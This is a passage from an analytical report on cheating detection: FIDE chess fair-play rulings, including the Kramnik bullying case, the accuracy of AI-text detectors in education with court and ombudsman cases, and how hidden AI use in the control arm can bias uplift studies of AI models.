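That connection was obvious in a case from Ljubljana. After a game in 2025, arbiters found a phone hidden in a young player's shoe, with the position from the game open on Chess.com. In FIDE's *Alleged Cheating at ‘Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025’* (2026), the ethics commission convicted the player on this evidence and banned the player for two years. The player had not confessed or responded to the accusation. Regan had analysed the games, but the commission considered his report irrelevant and did not publish the result. That was reasonable for deciding guilt, but the result could still have mattered for the penalty, as the first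 chamber had recognised in Shevchenko's case.

### A record of cheating elsewhere

The evidence against Hans Niemann concerned his past online games. Nobody found a device, an accomplice or a witness to show that he cheated in person, and neither Regan nor FIDE's investigators found statistical evidence that he did.

A history of online cheating reasonably raises the prior odds that a player cheated, but it cannot replace evidence about the game in question, and an ordinary score gives no reason to raise the odds further. Cheating at home also takes much less planning than smuggling a device past arbiters, so someone who has cheated online may never attempt it over the board.

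In October 2022 Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, alleging defamation, among other claims. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023 and the parties settled that August, so no court decided whether he had cheated.

### Searches, cameras and delayed broadcasts

Tournament organisers use physical safeguards mainly to deter cheats, but these also supplied the decisive evidence against Ricciardi and the player in Ljubljana. Under its *FPL Procedural Rules* (2023), FIDE pays an independent fair play officer or panel to monitor players and apply the safeguards at its own events. Smaller events cannot afford the same protection, and in its *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) FIDE only asks organisers for resources in proportion to the level of the tournament.

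A player's refusal to be searched can itself be evidence. FIDE banned one amateur for a year for refusing a metal scan, without finding that he had cheated. Tetimov and Ricciardi received two-year bans for cheating, so a player with a hidden device might prefer to refuse. The commission can remove that advantage by also treating the refusal as evidence of cheating, as it did with Tetimov.

However, it has to be sure that the player understood the request. Tetimov claimed that he spoke little Spanish, that the arbiters had not allowed his chosen witness, and that he did not know refusing would have consequences. The arbiters replied that he had not told them where to find the witness and that he had been searched at an earlier tournament. A translator, a witness and a written warning would have prevented most of this dispute.

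Searches can help innocent players too. Suppose a search finds 80% of hidden devices, and a player with a z-score just above 5 passes it. A clean result is five times as likely for an honest player as for one with a device, so odds of 350 to 1 in favour of cheating fall to 70 to 1. That is a probability of about 98.6%, below the 99% FIDE requires. A clean search would be weaker evidence if the player could have left a phone in the toilet or had an accomplice.

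Delaying the public broadcast, for example by 15 minutes, hinders accomplices outside the hall because help from anyone following the game online will usually arrive too late to be useful. An accomplice in the audience can still pass on the position, so organisers may also have to search spectators. If a player's moves become much worse whenever the broadcast is delayed, that is some evidence of outside help, but one or two bad games do not establish a pattern.

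Camera footage can make the statistical analysis more powerful. Shevchenko's opponents remembered that he had often left the board, but a camera outside the toilets would have recorded exactly when. Analysts could then have compared his moves after each visit with the rest, much as Chess.com does with moves made after a player switches windows. The same comparison could help an honest player who needs the toilet often, by showing that their play did not improve after the visits.

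### What the accused can see

Before their hearing, Tetimov and Ricciardi received the complete case file, including the expert reports. Regan's analysis stated which engines he had used, what rating he had assumed and which kinds of moves he had excluded. The players could have challenged any of these choices or asked another expert to repeat the test, but neither did, and neither attended the hearing.

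A major advantage of Regan's explainable model is that an accused player can challenge its analysis, which would be hard to do with an opaque program. Even with disclosure, the player is at a disadvantage, since FIDE pays Regan and few players could afford their own expert. The commission partly made up for this by asking Watkins, who had no previous formal role at FIDE, to check the evidence.

Online platforms disclose much less. Under World Chess' *Fair Play Policy*, FIDE's official gaming platform, FIDE Online Arena, can close accounts without providing evidence. Outside official FIDE competitions, players can appeal only against suspensions of at least six months and must pay a €100 deposit, which is refunded if they win. Niemann could dispute Chess.com's conclusions about his online games, but he could not repeat the analysis without its methods.

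Keeping evidence secret is tolerable when a player only loses a free account, but harder to justify when the decision affects the player elsewhere. World Chess reports all suspensions to the player's national federation, which may then suspect the player on evidence that neither of them has seen. A platform could reduce this harm by showing the evidence to an independent expert who agrees to keep the methods confidential.

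FIDE's rules and rulings support the following uses of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can support | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics alone | Above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, a presumption of cheating that the player must rebut; below that, closer monitoring or an investigation | None of the convictions described here |
| Statistics with other evidence | From a z-score of 2.50, support for a conviction if all the evidence together meets the standard of comfortable satisfaction | Tetimov, Ricciardi |
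| Physical evidence alone | A conviction, if it connects the player with forbidden help or an attempt to get it | The phone in the shoe in Ljubljana |

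## Limiting the harm of false accusations

In July 2026 FIDE banned Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion whom Topalov's team accused in 2006, for publicly linking other players with cheating. He published his suspicions before anyone else could check them, and at least one of the players he named became seriously ill with worry.

### Kramnik's posts and his defence

From September 2023, Kramnik used X and YouTube to campaign against cheating in online chess, mainly in Chess.com's Titled Tuesday, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". On 17 May 2024 he posted a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays" and added "Enjoy". Both examples appear in FIDE's *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*, the ruling of 3 July 2026 on complaints from its Management Board and Fair Play Commission.

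The commission said Kramnik had persistently harassed three grandmasters, Hikaru Nakamura, David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, and had also targeted children, some as young as ten. In October 2024 Kramnik publicly asked Chess.com whether Naroditsky "was allowed to use the chess engine". Kramnik told the judges that Naroditsky had admitted running an engine during some online games, and that he himself only wanted to know how an engine on a second monitor could follow the moves automatically.

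According to the commission, Kramnik relied on winning streaks, the accuracy of games and performance ratings, which express a player's results as the rating that would normally produce them. The commission asked Regan, Smerdon and Sonas to review his claims. All three found the streaks normal and objected that accuracy and performance ratings cannot reliably prove misconduct. Like Danailov's match counts in 2006, accuracy is flawed because it depends on how forced the positions were. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

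Kramnik denied accusing anyone. He said he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations, that "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event in general, and that he was not responsible for how others read his posts. He also said Naroditsky and others had insulted him first. He said he was willing to submit his evidence for independent review, but he refused to answer the commission's questions because he thought it had no jurisdiction.

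### What the judges decided

The three judges upheld eight of the eleven charges, only two of them unanimously:

| Charge | Outcome | Dissenting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying; failing to be a role model | Upheld | None |
| Disrespect for others' dignity; failing to safeguard it; psychological abuse; unjustified accusations; reckless accusations of cheating | Upheld | Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel |
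| Failing to cooperate with the investigation | Upheld | Alan Borda |
| Breaching the duty of integrity; breaching the duty of responsibility; causing reputational harm | Dismissed | Alan Borda |

Arfa and the majority disagreed about whether publishing someone's statistics amounts to accusing them. Arfa thought it did not, and compared the posts with an earlier case in which a player had left a tournament without saying that anyone had cheated. The majority asked what readers would foreseeably conclude, which is the better test here because a heading like "Cheating Tuesdays" leads readers to see the numbers below it as evidence of cheating. Arfa had also joined the unanimous finding of bullying, in which the panel treated that phrase as an explicit allegation of cheating.

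He had a better point about the method, since all three judges agreed that the experts had seen too little of it to prove it unreliable. FIDE also stressed in its announcement that the proceedings were not meant to settle whether the method was scientifically valid. Yet the majority held that it gave Kramnik no adequate grounds for accusing anyone, partly because the experts had criticised it. These positions are compatible if accusers have to show that a method works before using it against named people. Without that requirement, anyone could protect an accusation from challenge by keeping the method secret.

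Arfa also cited the opinions of other top players. Caruana had said he did not respect Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating, but his remark was about an event, and the majority rightly held that general worries cannot justify accusing a particular person. Alireza Firouzja had said of Naroditsky, "This guy should be banned or something", but Smerdon's survey is a good reason not to treat a strong player's suspicion as evidence.

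The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The judges found that FIDE's code does not allow both penalties for the same offence. They banned Kramnik for two years from FIDE competitions and from working as an arbiter, organiser or coach. They suspended the second year on condition that he commits no further breach during a three-year probation. He must also do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community.

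Kramnik appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations, as Aleshin (2026) reported in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*. He then went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). News outlets had reported no outcome by 5 December. In September, Kramnik also said he was suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.

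### What happened to Navara and Naroditsky

Navara came third in a table of Titled Tuesday statistics that Kramnik posted in May 2024. He had played in only nine of the tournaments covered and had not won a prize in any. In his 2025 blog post *Because we care*, Navara calculates that if 200,000 people read Kramnik's post and 1% of them began to suspect him, that would be 2,000 people.

The table covered play with less than ten seconds left on the clock. Navara objected that someone using a program to play fast would seldom let the clock run that low, and that he himself had lost three games on time in normal positions. His argument does not rule out consulting an engine by hand, which takes time. But Regan also examined the games and, by Navara's account, found his play in time trouble above average for his rating but by no means exceptional.

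Navara lost sleep and concentration and had to see a psychiatrist and a psychotherapist. The Management Board's complaint also lists panic attacks and a 68-point drop in his rating for rapid chess, which is played with shorter time limits. In June 2024 he had suicidal thoughts, which he says have recurred in very difficult situations since he was 15.

Navara had complained to FIDE the day after the list of twelve appeared, and asked repeatedly to see the calculations about him. After an early message of support, no FIDE official except Regan replied for more than six months. Then the legal director told him that the ethics commission could act only on a formal complaint, but declined to explain what was wrong with Navara's, because helping one side would not be neutral. The director added that nobody at FIDE doubted Navara's reputation. Kramnik told the judges that Navara blamed only FIDE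 for his distress, but in the blog post Navara blames both FIDE and Kramnik.

Three friends of Naroditsky described a similar effect on him. They said he worried obsessively about his reputation, lost weight from stress and became fixated on proving his innocence. Kramnik dismissed this as personal opinion and pointed out that Naroditsky had kept working and seemed in excellent spirits on a broadcast in October 2025. People can keep working while in distress, so this does little to contradict the friends. However, their accounts are less direct evidence than Navara's account of his own experience.

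Naroditsky died that month, aged 29. According to the news site Firstpost, the local medical examiner gave the cause as probable cardiac arrhythmia due to systemic sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and ruled the death an accident. AP's earlier report, *Chess grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky died of abnormal heartbeat from accidental overdose*, cited a toxicology report that found methamphetamine and kratom, a substance related to opioids. Neither the examiner nor the toxicology report attributed his death to the accusations. The Fair Play Commission mentioned the death for context and said it was not implying that Kramnik had caused it.

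### FIDE's rules against unfounded accusations

Under its Fair Play Regulations, FIDE can punish anyone who accuses a player of cheating, even in private, without acceptable grounds for a reasonable suspicion. The one exception is that, during a competition, a player or team captain may privately report any suspicion to an arbiter or anti-cheating official, who can then watch the suspected person more closely. Anyone who files a formal complaint during a tournament must first be told the penalty for a manifestly unfounded complaint.

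FIDE defines a manifestly unfounded accusation as one that rests mainly on emotion and has little or no evidence behind it. An accusation avoids this label if a reasonable person would believe, from the evidence presented, that cheating *could* have occurred. This standard is much lower than the one for convicting a player.

Someone who fails the test may receive a warning. The Fair Play Commission can refer severe or repeated cases to the ethics commission. It treats a case as severe when the accusation damages or distracts the accused player, which normally happens because the accuser has told other players or posted on social media.

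FIDE does not accept complaints based only on a player performing above their rating. Without this rule, officials would mostly investigate players who were lucky or improving fast. FIDE also keeps its investigations confidential, so it can dismiss a case without the public ever connecting the player with cheating.

### Whether the rules silence sound suspicions

These rules may also deter people whose suspicions are right. When a player uses assistance selectively, an opponent can often notice only a few surprisingly good moves. Only officials can search a player, and only the platform has the browser records, so a complainant may lack the evidence that an investigation would produce. The exception for private reports applies only during the competition, so someone who becomes suspicious later, while replaying the games at home, takes a greater risk by reporting it.

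The low bar and the mild first penalty limit this risk. FIDE could reduce it further by extending the exception to private reports made after the event, and by reserving penalties for people who spread an accusation or make one they know is false.

Leaving reports unanswered may discourage people from reporting more than any penalty would. The majority blamed Kramnik for not using FIDE's confidential procedures. But the judges also dismissed the integrity charge, because he had offered to help FIDE fight cheating and nothing had come of it. It is doubtful that FIDE would have had to investigate Titled Tuesday, because its regulations cover online chess in official FIDE competitions and say only that it *may* monitor private events, such as those with prize money or top players. Kramnik said that Chess.com, which was responsible for the event, had ignored his requests as well.

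That is a good reason to fix the channels, but it doesn't justify publishing names. A suspicion no more reliable than those in Smerdon's tournament is enough to justify watching a player more closely, as long as officials keep it private, because the extra scrutiny does little harm to an honest player. But at Regan's estimated rate of online cheating, nearly everyone publicly named on such a suspicion would be innocent.

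### Handling suspicion scores

Platforms, exam boards and research teams should not publish scores that make a named person look like a cheat. The judges in Kramnik's case observed that nobody responsible for the other detection systems publishes such scores. Chess.com's report on Niemann is an exception, but the observation fairly describes normal practice.

Ranked lists are especially misleading because someone is always at the top. If 500 honest players enter an event, chance alone will give the twelve highest scorers z-scores of about 2 or more. Readers who see only those names cannot know that an event without cheating would have produced a similar list. Someone who wants to warn the public about an event can publish an estimate of how common cheating is without naming any players, as Chess.com did for Titled Tuesday.

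Anyone who makes a claim about a person should disclose the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. Kramnik complained that the experts had studied winning streaks when he meant "overperforming streaks", and that critics on Reddit had tested his figures from May 2024 against matches played later that year. He could have prevented both disputes by publishing his definitions and a list of the games he used.

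Navara accepts that platforms need some secrecy but points out that Kramnik's table already included exact figures and a description of what it measured, so hiding the remaining details protected nothing. When a method must stay secret, an independent expert should check the result before anyone acts on it.

The person concerned should see the calculation and be able to respond before the score reaches anyone outside the inquiry, because they may know of errors that the analyst cannot see. Navara noticed that the table listed Frederic Svane as an international master, with an old blitz rating well below his recent results, when he was already a grandmaster rated 2636. An outdated rating that is too low can make a player's normal play look unusually strong.

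The person also needs a named contact and a date by which to expect a reply. If the inquiry clears them, the organisation should tell them so in writing. If the suspicion was public, it should also offer to publish the result, because a private assurance like the one Navara received cannot reach the people who read the original post.

Finally, investigators should record, preferably before they run the test, what drew their attention to this person, how many other people they checked, and which measures and periods they tried. Without this record, nobody can work out how likely the whole search was to produce such a score by chance.

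They should also keep fixed copies of the data and any posts they rely on. Much of the evidence against Kramnik consisted of links to his posts, and the judges set aside whatever they considered too unreliable, because a linked post can change or disappear before an appeal.

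## Detecting hidden AI use in exams and coursework

An examiner who suspects a student of using AI usually has only one finished text, and no engine can grade its sentences the way a chess engine grades moves. Many universities therefore use AI-text detectors, which score how closely a text resembles machine writing. Detectors have become much more accurate since 2023, but their scores are still weaker evidence than a chess z-score. Universities have punished students based on these scores.

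### How detectors judge a text

Early detectors measured how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and AI text tends to contain fewer unlikely words than human text. If the words of a text had probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on up to p_n, the usual measure is

perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

If a language model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely choices. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, also uses burstiness, or how much predictability varies within the text.

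A detector can measure a text's perplexity with a different model from the one that wrote it. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, used GPT-2, from 2019, to measure the perplexity of essays by seven newer GPT models, and trained a separate detector for each. Every detector was very good at telling its own model's essays from human ones. But Hao tested them on only 100 human essays, and a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human essays would have a 13% chance of flagging none of those 100.

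Other detectors are classifiers, programs trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. GPTZero's competitors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Hao notes that classifiers that learn directly from raw text are usually slightly more accurate than those given chosen features such as perplexity. However, their results are hard to explain, and they may fail on a new exam question or a new AI model. Regan avoided neural networks in chess for similar reasons.

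An AI company can also make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark. The model slightly favours words from a secret list, which can change from one word to the next. If the list always contains half the vocabulary, a 400-word text without the watermark should include about 200 listed words, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 250 therefore has a z-score of 5. This calculation needs no rating for the writer, because the company knows how often listed words occur by chance. The method works only for models whose makers add a watermark, and Hao warns that even modest paraphrasing can weaken or erase the signal, so a text without a detectable watermark may still come from AI.

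### What a detector score leaves out

Essays have no equivalent of the best move or the player rating in chess, so a detector can only compare the text with human writing in general. That comparison doesn't show whether the student could have written it.

An examiner can also compare the text with the student's earlier work. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, accepts such comparisons in its *Casework note* on AI if the student knows which pieces the university is using and can explain any differences. But earlier essays may be on other subjects, and those written since 2022 may also contain AI text.

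A detector's percentage is also easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated", which could be read as the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. None of these is the probability that the student broke the rules, which also depends on the base rate and on what the rules allow.

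The same detector score can mean different things for different kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, looked for the threshold at which each detector best separated human from AI passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for extracts from novels.

Editing adds a difficulty that chess does not have. A copied engine move is still the engine's move, but a student can rewrite an AI draft or have AI polish their own. The two results may look alike, even though one student may have contributed all the ideas and the other none.

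### How often current detectors are wrong

AI detectors got a bad reputation in 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary (*Who Wrote This?*). The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words (*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 2026).

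The most relevant recent test is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which ran GPTZero and Pangram on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The applications dated from 2020 to 2025, and each included at least five essays. Those from the first three years almost certainly contained no ChatGPT text, so any flag was a false alarm. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these early applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, although there were too few false alarms to rule out a modest difference.

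These low rates depended on how the verdicts were counted and how the essays were prepared. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only when GPTZero judged it "AI written" with high confidence. When they also accepted "mixed" verdicts and lower confidence, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. They also removed headers and question text from the essays, which changed 1,015 verdicts, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An examiner who pastes in a whole file may therefore get a different answer from one who pastes in only the student's words.

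Three other tests measured both kinds of error:

- Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from product reviews to novels, and AI versions of each. They fitted the thresholds to the same passages, so their figures show the detectors at their best.
- Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by published authors and on AI passages. For some of the AI passages, the model had seen five examples of an author's writing and imitated the style.
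- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 abstracts of academic articles. They had an AI model rewrite the abstracts or write new ones from the articles, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that alters AI text to escape detection.

| Error | Test | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work flagged | Isley and colleagues, applicants before ChatGPT | 0.3% | 0.8% |
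| Human work flagged | Jabarian and Imas, six genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% |
| Human work flagged | Epoch AI, published authors | 0% | 0% |
| Human work flagged | Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| AI text missed | Jabarian and Imas, six genres | 0–2% | 0–7% |
| AI text missed | Epoch AI, simple prompt | 0% | 1% |
| AI text missed | Epoch AI, imitated style | 10% | 11% |
| AI text missed | Karr and colleagues, new abstracts | 3% | 15–16% |
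| AI text missed | Karr and colleagues, after humanizer | over 96% | 96% |

A detector that recorded no false positives may still make mistakes. One with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of correctly classifying all 495 of Epoch AI's human passages. Originality.ai, which Epoch AI also tested, flagged 19 of them, mostly fiction.

How often detectors catch AI text depends heavily on how hard the student tries to hide it. A student can have the model imitate their style by giving it a few old essays, and Epoch AI found that detectors missed 24 to 29% of scientific writing in an imitated style. Humanizers may work even better. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram could still detect text altered by StealthGPT, but a year later Karr and colleagues found that a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, evaded both detectors they tested almost completely. They did not check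 whether the altered abstracts kept their meaning, so a marker might notice distortions that a detector misses.

Results for lightly edited text are inconsistent. When Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The order was reversed for human-written peer reviews that AI had polished. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram labelled 74.7% of a difficult set as human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human. The second comparison counts "mixed" verdicts as detections, which may explain part of the reversal. A university that allows polishing but forbids drafting cannot rely on these programs to tell whether a student used AI to polish or to draft.

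Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of the chemistry abstracts. AI help seems a more likely explanation for the difference than writing style, because neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science. Karr and colleagues, however, suggest that long words and academic vocabulary raise the scores in the humanities.

The choice of program matters even more with free tools. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing company. On texts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. Human editing raised the rate from 25% to 32% for one detector and lowered it from 17% to 8% for another. One author works for the editing company, but that affiliation can't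 explain such a wide spread.

### A cohort of 1,000 scripts

Suppose a university checks 1,000 scripts using a detector with 80% power and a 1% false positive rate. If 100 students used AI, the detector flags 80 of them and nine of the 900 honest students, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If only ten students used AI, more than half the flags are wrong. The table also includes a better detector and a cohort in which every AI user runs their text through a humanizer, which cuts the power to 4%.

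| AI users | Power | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.3% | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 100 | 4% | 1% | 4 | 9 | 69% |

The base rate can be much higher than 10% in unsupervised work. In the 2025 applications that Isley and colleagues examined, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants, although all had signed a statement that they had not used AI. With a base rate of 56%, only about 1% of the flags in the example would be wrong. In a supervised exam hall, most of the same detector's flags might be wrong.

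A false positive rate of 1% is lenient by chess standards. It corresponds to a z-score of 2.3, below the minimum of 2.50 that FIDE accepts as supporting evidence. If 100 of the 1,000 students used AI, a flag alone would give 99% confidence only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,100 honest scripts. Demonstrating such a low rate would require testing the detector on more than 3,000 human-written scripts without a false alarm.

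An honest student's risk of a false flag also grows with the number of pieces they submit. If GPTZero's errors were independent, a 0.8% chance of at least one false flag across five essays would become a 6% chance across 40 pieces of work. But a style that triggers a detector once will probably trigger it again. Fewer honest students would then be accused than if errors were independent, but some would be accused several times, and a second flag would add little evidence against them.

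### AI-written answers and real markers

In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted ChatGPT's answers to real undergraduate psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students (Scimex's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*). The human markers, who did not know about the test, failed to detect 94% of the AI answers and gave them higher grades on average than real students' answers, according to the University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*.

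Isley and colleagues provide later evidence, although their study did not involve planting fake applications. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, staff read the essays without a detector. After controlling for about 400 other facts about each applicant, the researchers found that each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, or about 3.5 points lower for a typical AI user, even though AI had improved the general quality of the essays. Differences that the data don't record may explain some of the gap, but it suggests that readers often recognised and disliked AI writing.

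The team asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI. The officers rated an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When an officer thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero had classified it as AI 68% of the time. Such a suspicion roughly doubles the odds of AI use, about the same as an accusation in Smerdon's chess tournament. If 10% of a cohort used AI, such a suspicion would be right only about one time in five.

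The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected of AI use, even after the team controlled for each essay's actual origin and its quality as measured by an AI model. An honest applicant whose prose sounds like AI can therefore lose marks without being accused.

### Evidence of how the student worked

Records of the writing process can show more than the finished text. Hao explains that people pause, type in bursts, go back and revise, while a pasted essay appears all at once. Copying an AI answer by hand also produces different typing patterns from composing a text, and Hao cites studies that use keystrokes to tell the two apart. These records resemble the browser data that Chess.com uses, and they work best when the exam board controls the software. They cannot identify a student who got the argument from AI but wrote the text unaided. Pasted text may also come from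 an honest student who drafted the essay at home in another program.

Notes, drafts and a document's edit history are easier to collect after a suspicion arises, but they are also easier to fake than a keystroke log, since AI can produce a rough draft as easily as a polished one. Even so, a detailed history that fits the student's account is good evidence in the student's favour, and Karr and colleagues recommend examining it before imposing any penalty.

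When all students answer the same few questions, examiners can compare their work with AI answers. Hao describes GPTCollider, a program that checks a submitted essay for substantial overlap with a pool of, for example, 200 AI essays on the same question. The student can inspect the matching passages, which is impossible with an unexplained score. The method is similar to counting a chess player's matches with an engine, and it carries the same danger as Danailov's counts in 2006. Any two essays on a narrow question will share some material, so examiners need to know how closely honest answers, preferably from before ChatGPT, resemble the AI pool.

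An oral exam, or viva, tests whether students understand what they submitted. It can settle a case quickly if the student admits using AI, as happened in one of the OIA's published cases. Otherwise, a poor performance is ambiguous, because a student who wrote an essay months earlier may have forgotten much of it. A student who used AI may also do well by studying the essay before the viva. The OIA advises universities to allow for the time that has passed and to ask how the student prepared the work as well as about its content.

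### Supervised exams and different tasks

Some institutions now try to prevent AI use instead of detecting it. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British body with almost 260,000 members, allowed remote exams during the pandemic but concluded that AI had made them too difficult to police, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. It moved its scheduled exams back to test centres from March 2026, except in countries that have no test centre (ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*). Candidates with medical needs may also still qualify for a remote exam (Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams*, 2026).

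Chess.com responded to the same problem by watching players through two cameras. Both approaches are reasonable, because a professional qualification affects the public for decades, while a chess platform depends on players who live far apart. Cheats still have to be detected under supervision, as the phone in the shoe in Ljubljana shows, but supervision lowers the base rate of cheating and makes it possible to find physical evidence.

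Supervised exams suit tasks that take a few hours, but a dissertation takes months. A university that wants to keep dissertations must either accept some hidden AI use or change its requirements. It could mark the drafts and a discussion of the work along with the final text, or permit AI and require students to declare it. Permitting AI removes the reason to hide it but changes what the grade measures. A declaration also depends on students' honesty. In the OIA case where the student confessed, the student did not include the form the university had provided for declaring AI use.

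### Programming contests

Programming contests are the closest parallel to chess. A computer checks every solution, and the organisers keep each submission and record when it was made. Sites such as Codeforces rate both contestants and problems, and a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating.

If the Elo formula applies, a contestant rated 1400 has a 5% chance of solving a problem rated 1900 and a 1% chance of solving one rated 2200. If the two results were independent, the contestant would solve both about once in 1,900 attempts. Among 2,000 honest contestants with that rating, about one would solve both by chance, so the organisers would still need other evidence of cheating.

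A contest also provides much less data than a chess tournament. It has only a handful of problems, each passed or failed, while a nine-round tournament gives a few hundred moves and a measure of how good each one was. A contestant who gets help with a single difficult problem could gain many places and leave only one surprising result. Submission times may help reveal this, since an honest contestant usually needs longer for a hard problem than for an easy one.

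### What courts and ombudsmen have required

In January 2026 a New York court annulled a misconduct finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University who has autism. According to *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a professor reported Newby after Turnitin scored his essay 100%. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both scored it 0%. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and the officer who had issued the finding also rejected his appeal.

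The court called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", largely because the professor had since sent Newby an email that undermined the accusation. The university had also broken its own rules by not letting him bring an adviser of his choice, ignoring his parents' results, and giving him no meaningful appeal. Those rules required a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. The court did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or on whether Newby had used AI.

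Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, lost a similar challenge the following week. The university had expelled Yang for using AI in an exam that allowed course materials but not AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the hearing panel found AI use more likely than not, without relying on detector evidence. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony as evidence, and trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. A state appeals court found substantial evidence for the decision. A federal court had already held that Yang received due process, including detailed notice and an advocate (LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*).

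The graders' ability to recognize AI writing is the weakest part of that case, given how often the admissions officers were wrong. One grader had also put the exam questions to an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. That similarity is evidence of AI use only if other students' answers were less similar to the program's. The irrelevant sources are better evidence because they are specific and Yang could respond to them.

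The OIA applies the same standard, the balance of probabilities, and says universities must prove misconduct rather than students disprove it. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the OIA published six case summaries that July. In several of them, the university had failed to consider the student's evidence properly:

- An autistic student described the planning and notes behind an essay and pointed out that the software had wrongly flagged an earlier one. The panel did not consider all of this evidence and withheld some of its own. After the OIA upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and cleared the student.
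- An international student did badly in a viva held long after the coursework was due. The OIA upheld the complaint because the university had relied on the viva alone and had not shared its evidence beforehand.
- A postgraduate's essay contained references that did not exist. The student supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts, but the university did not explain why it found them unconvincing. After the OIA raised this, it agreed to decide the case again.

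Newby and the first of these students are both autistic. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI writing. Two cases cannot establish a bias, but they are a good reason to check a student's other work before treating an unusual style as suspicious.

The outcome of a case depends heavily on the standard of proof. In the example of 1,000 scripts, if 100 students used AI, a flagged script has a 90% probability of being one of theirs, which is enough on the balance of probabilities. If only ten did, the probability is 45% and the case fails. Both figures are well below the 99% that FIDE requires before it bans a chess player, although expulsion from a doctoral programme can be just as damaging.

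## Keeping AI out of the control arm of an uplift study

AI companies use uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, to decide how strictly to guard a new model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to a stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4.

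Hidden AI use in the control arm makes AI look less helpful, and so less dangerous, than it is. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model at least doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous task. Novices succeed 10% of the time alone and 20% of the time with the model, so the model meets the threshold. If 30% of the control arm secretly uses AI, that arm succeeds 13% of the time. The model then appears to increase the success rate by a factor of only about 1.5, and the company doesn't add the safeguards.

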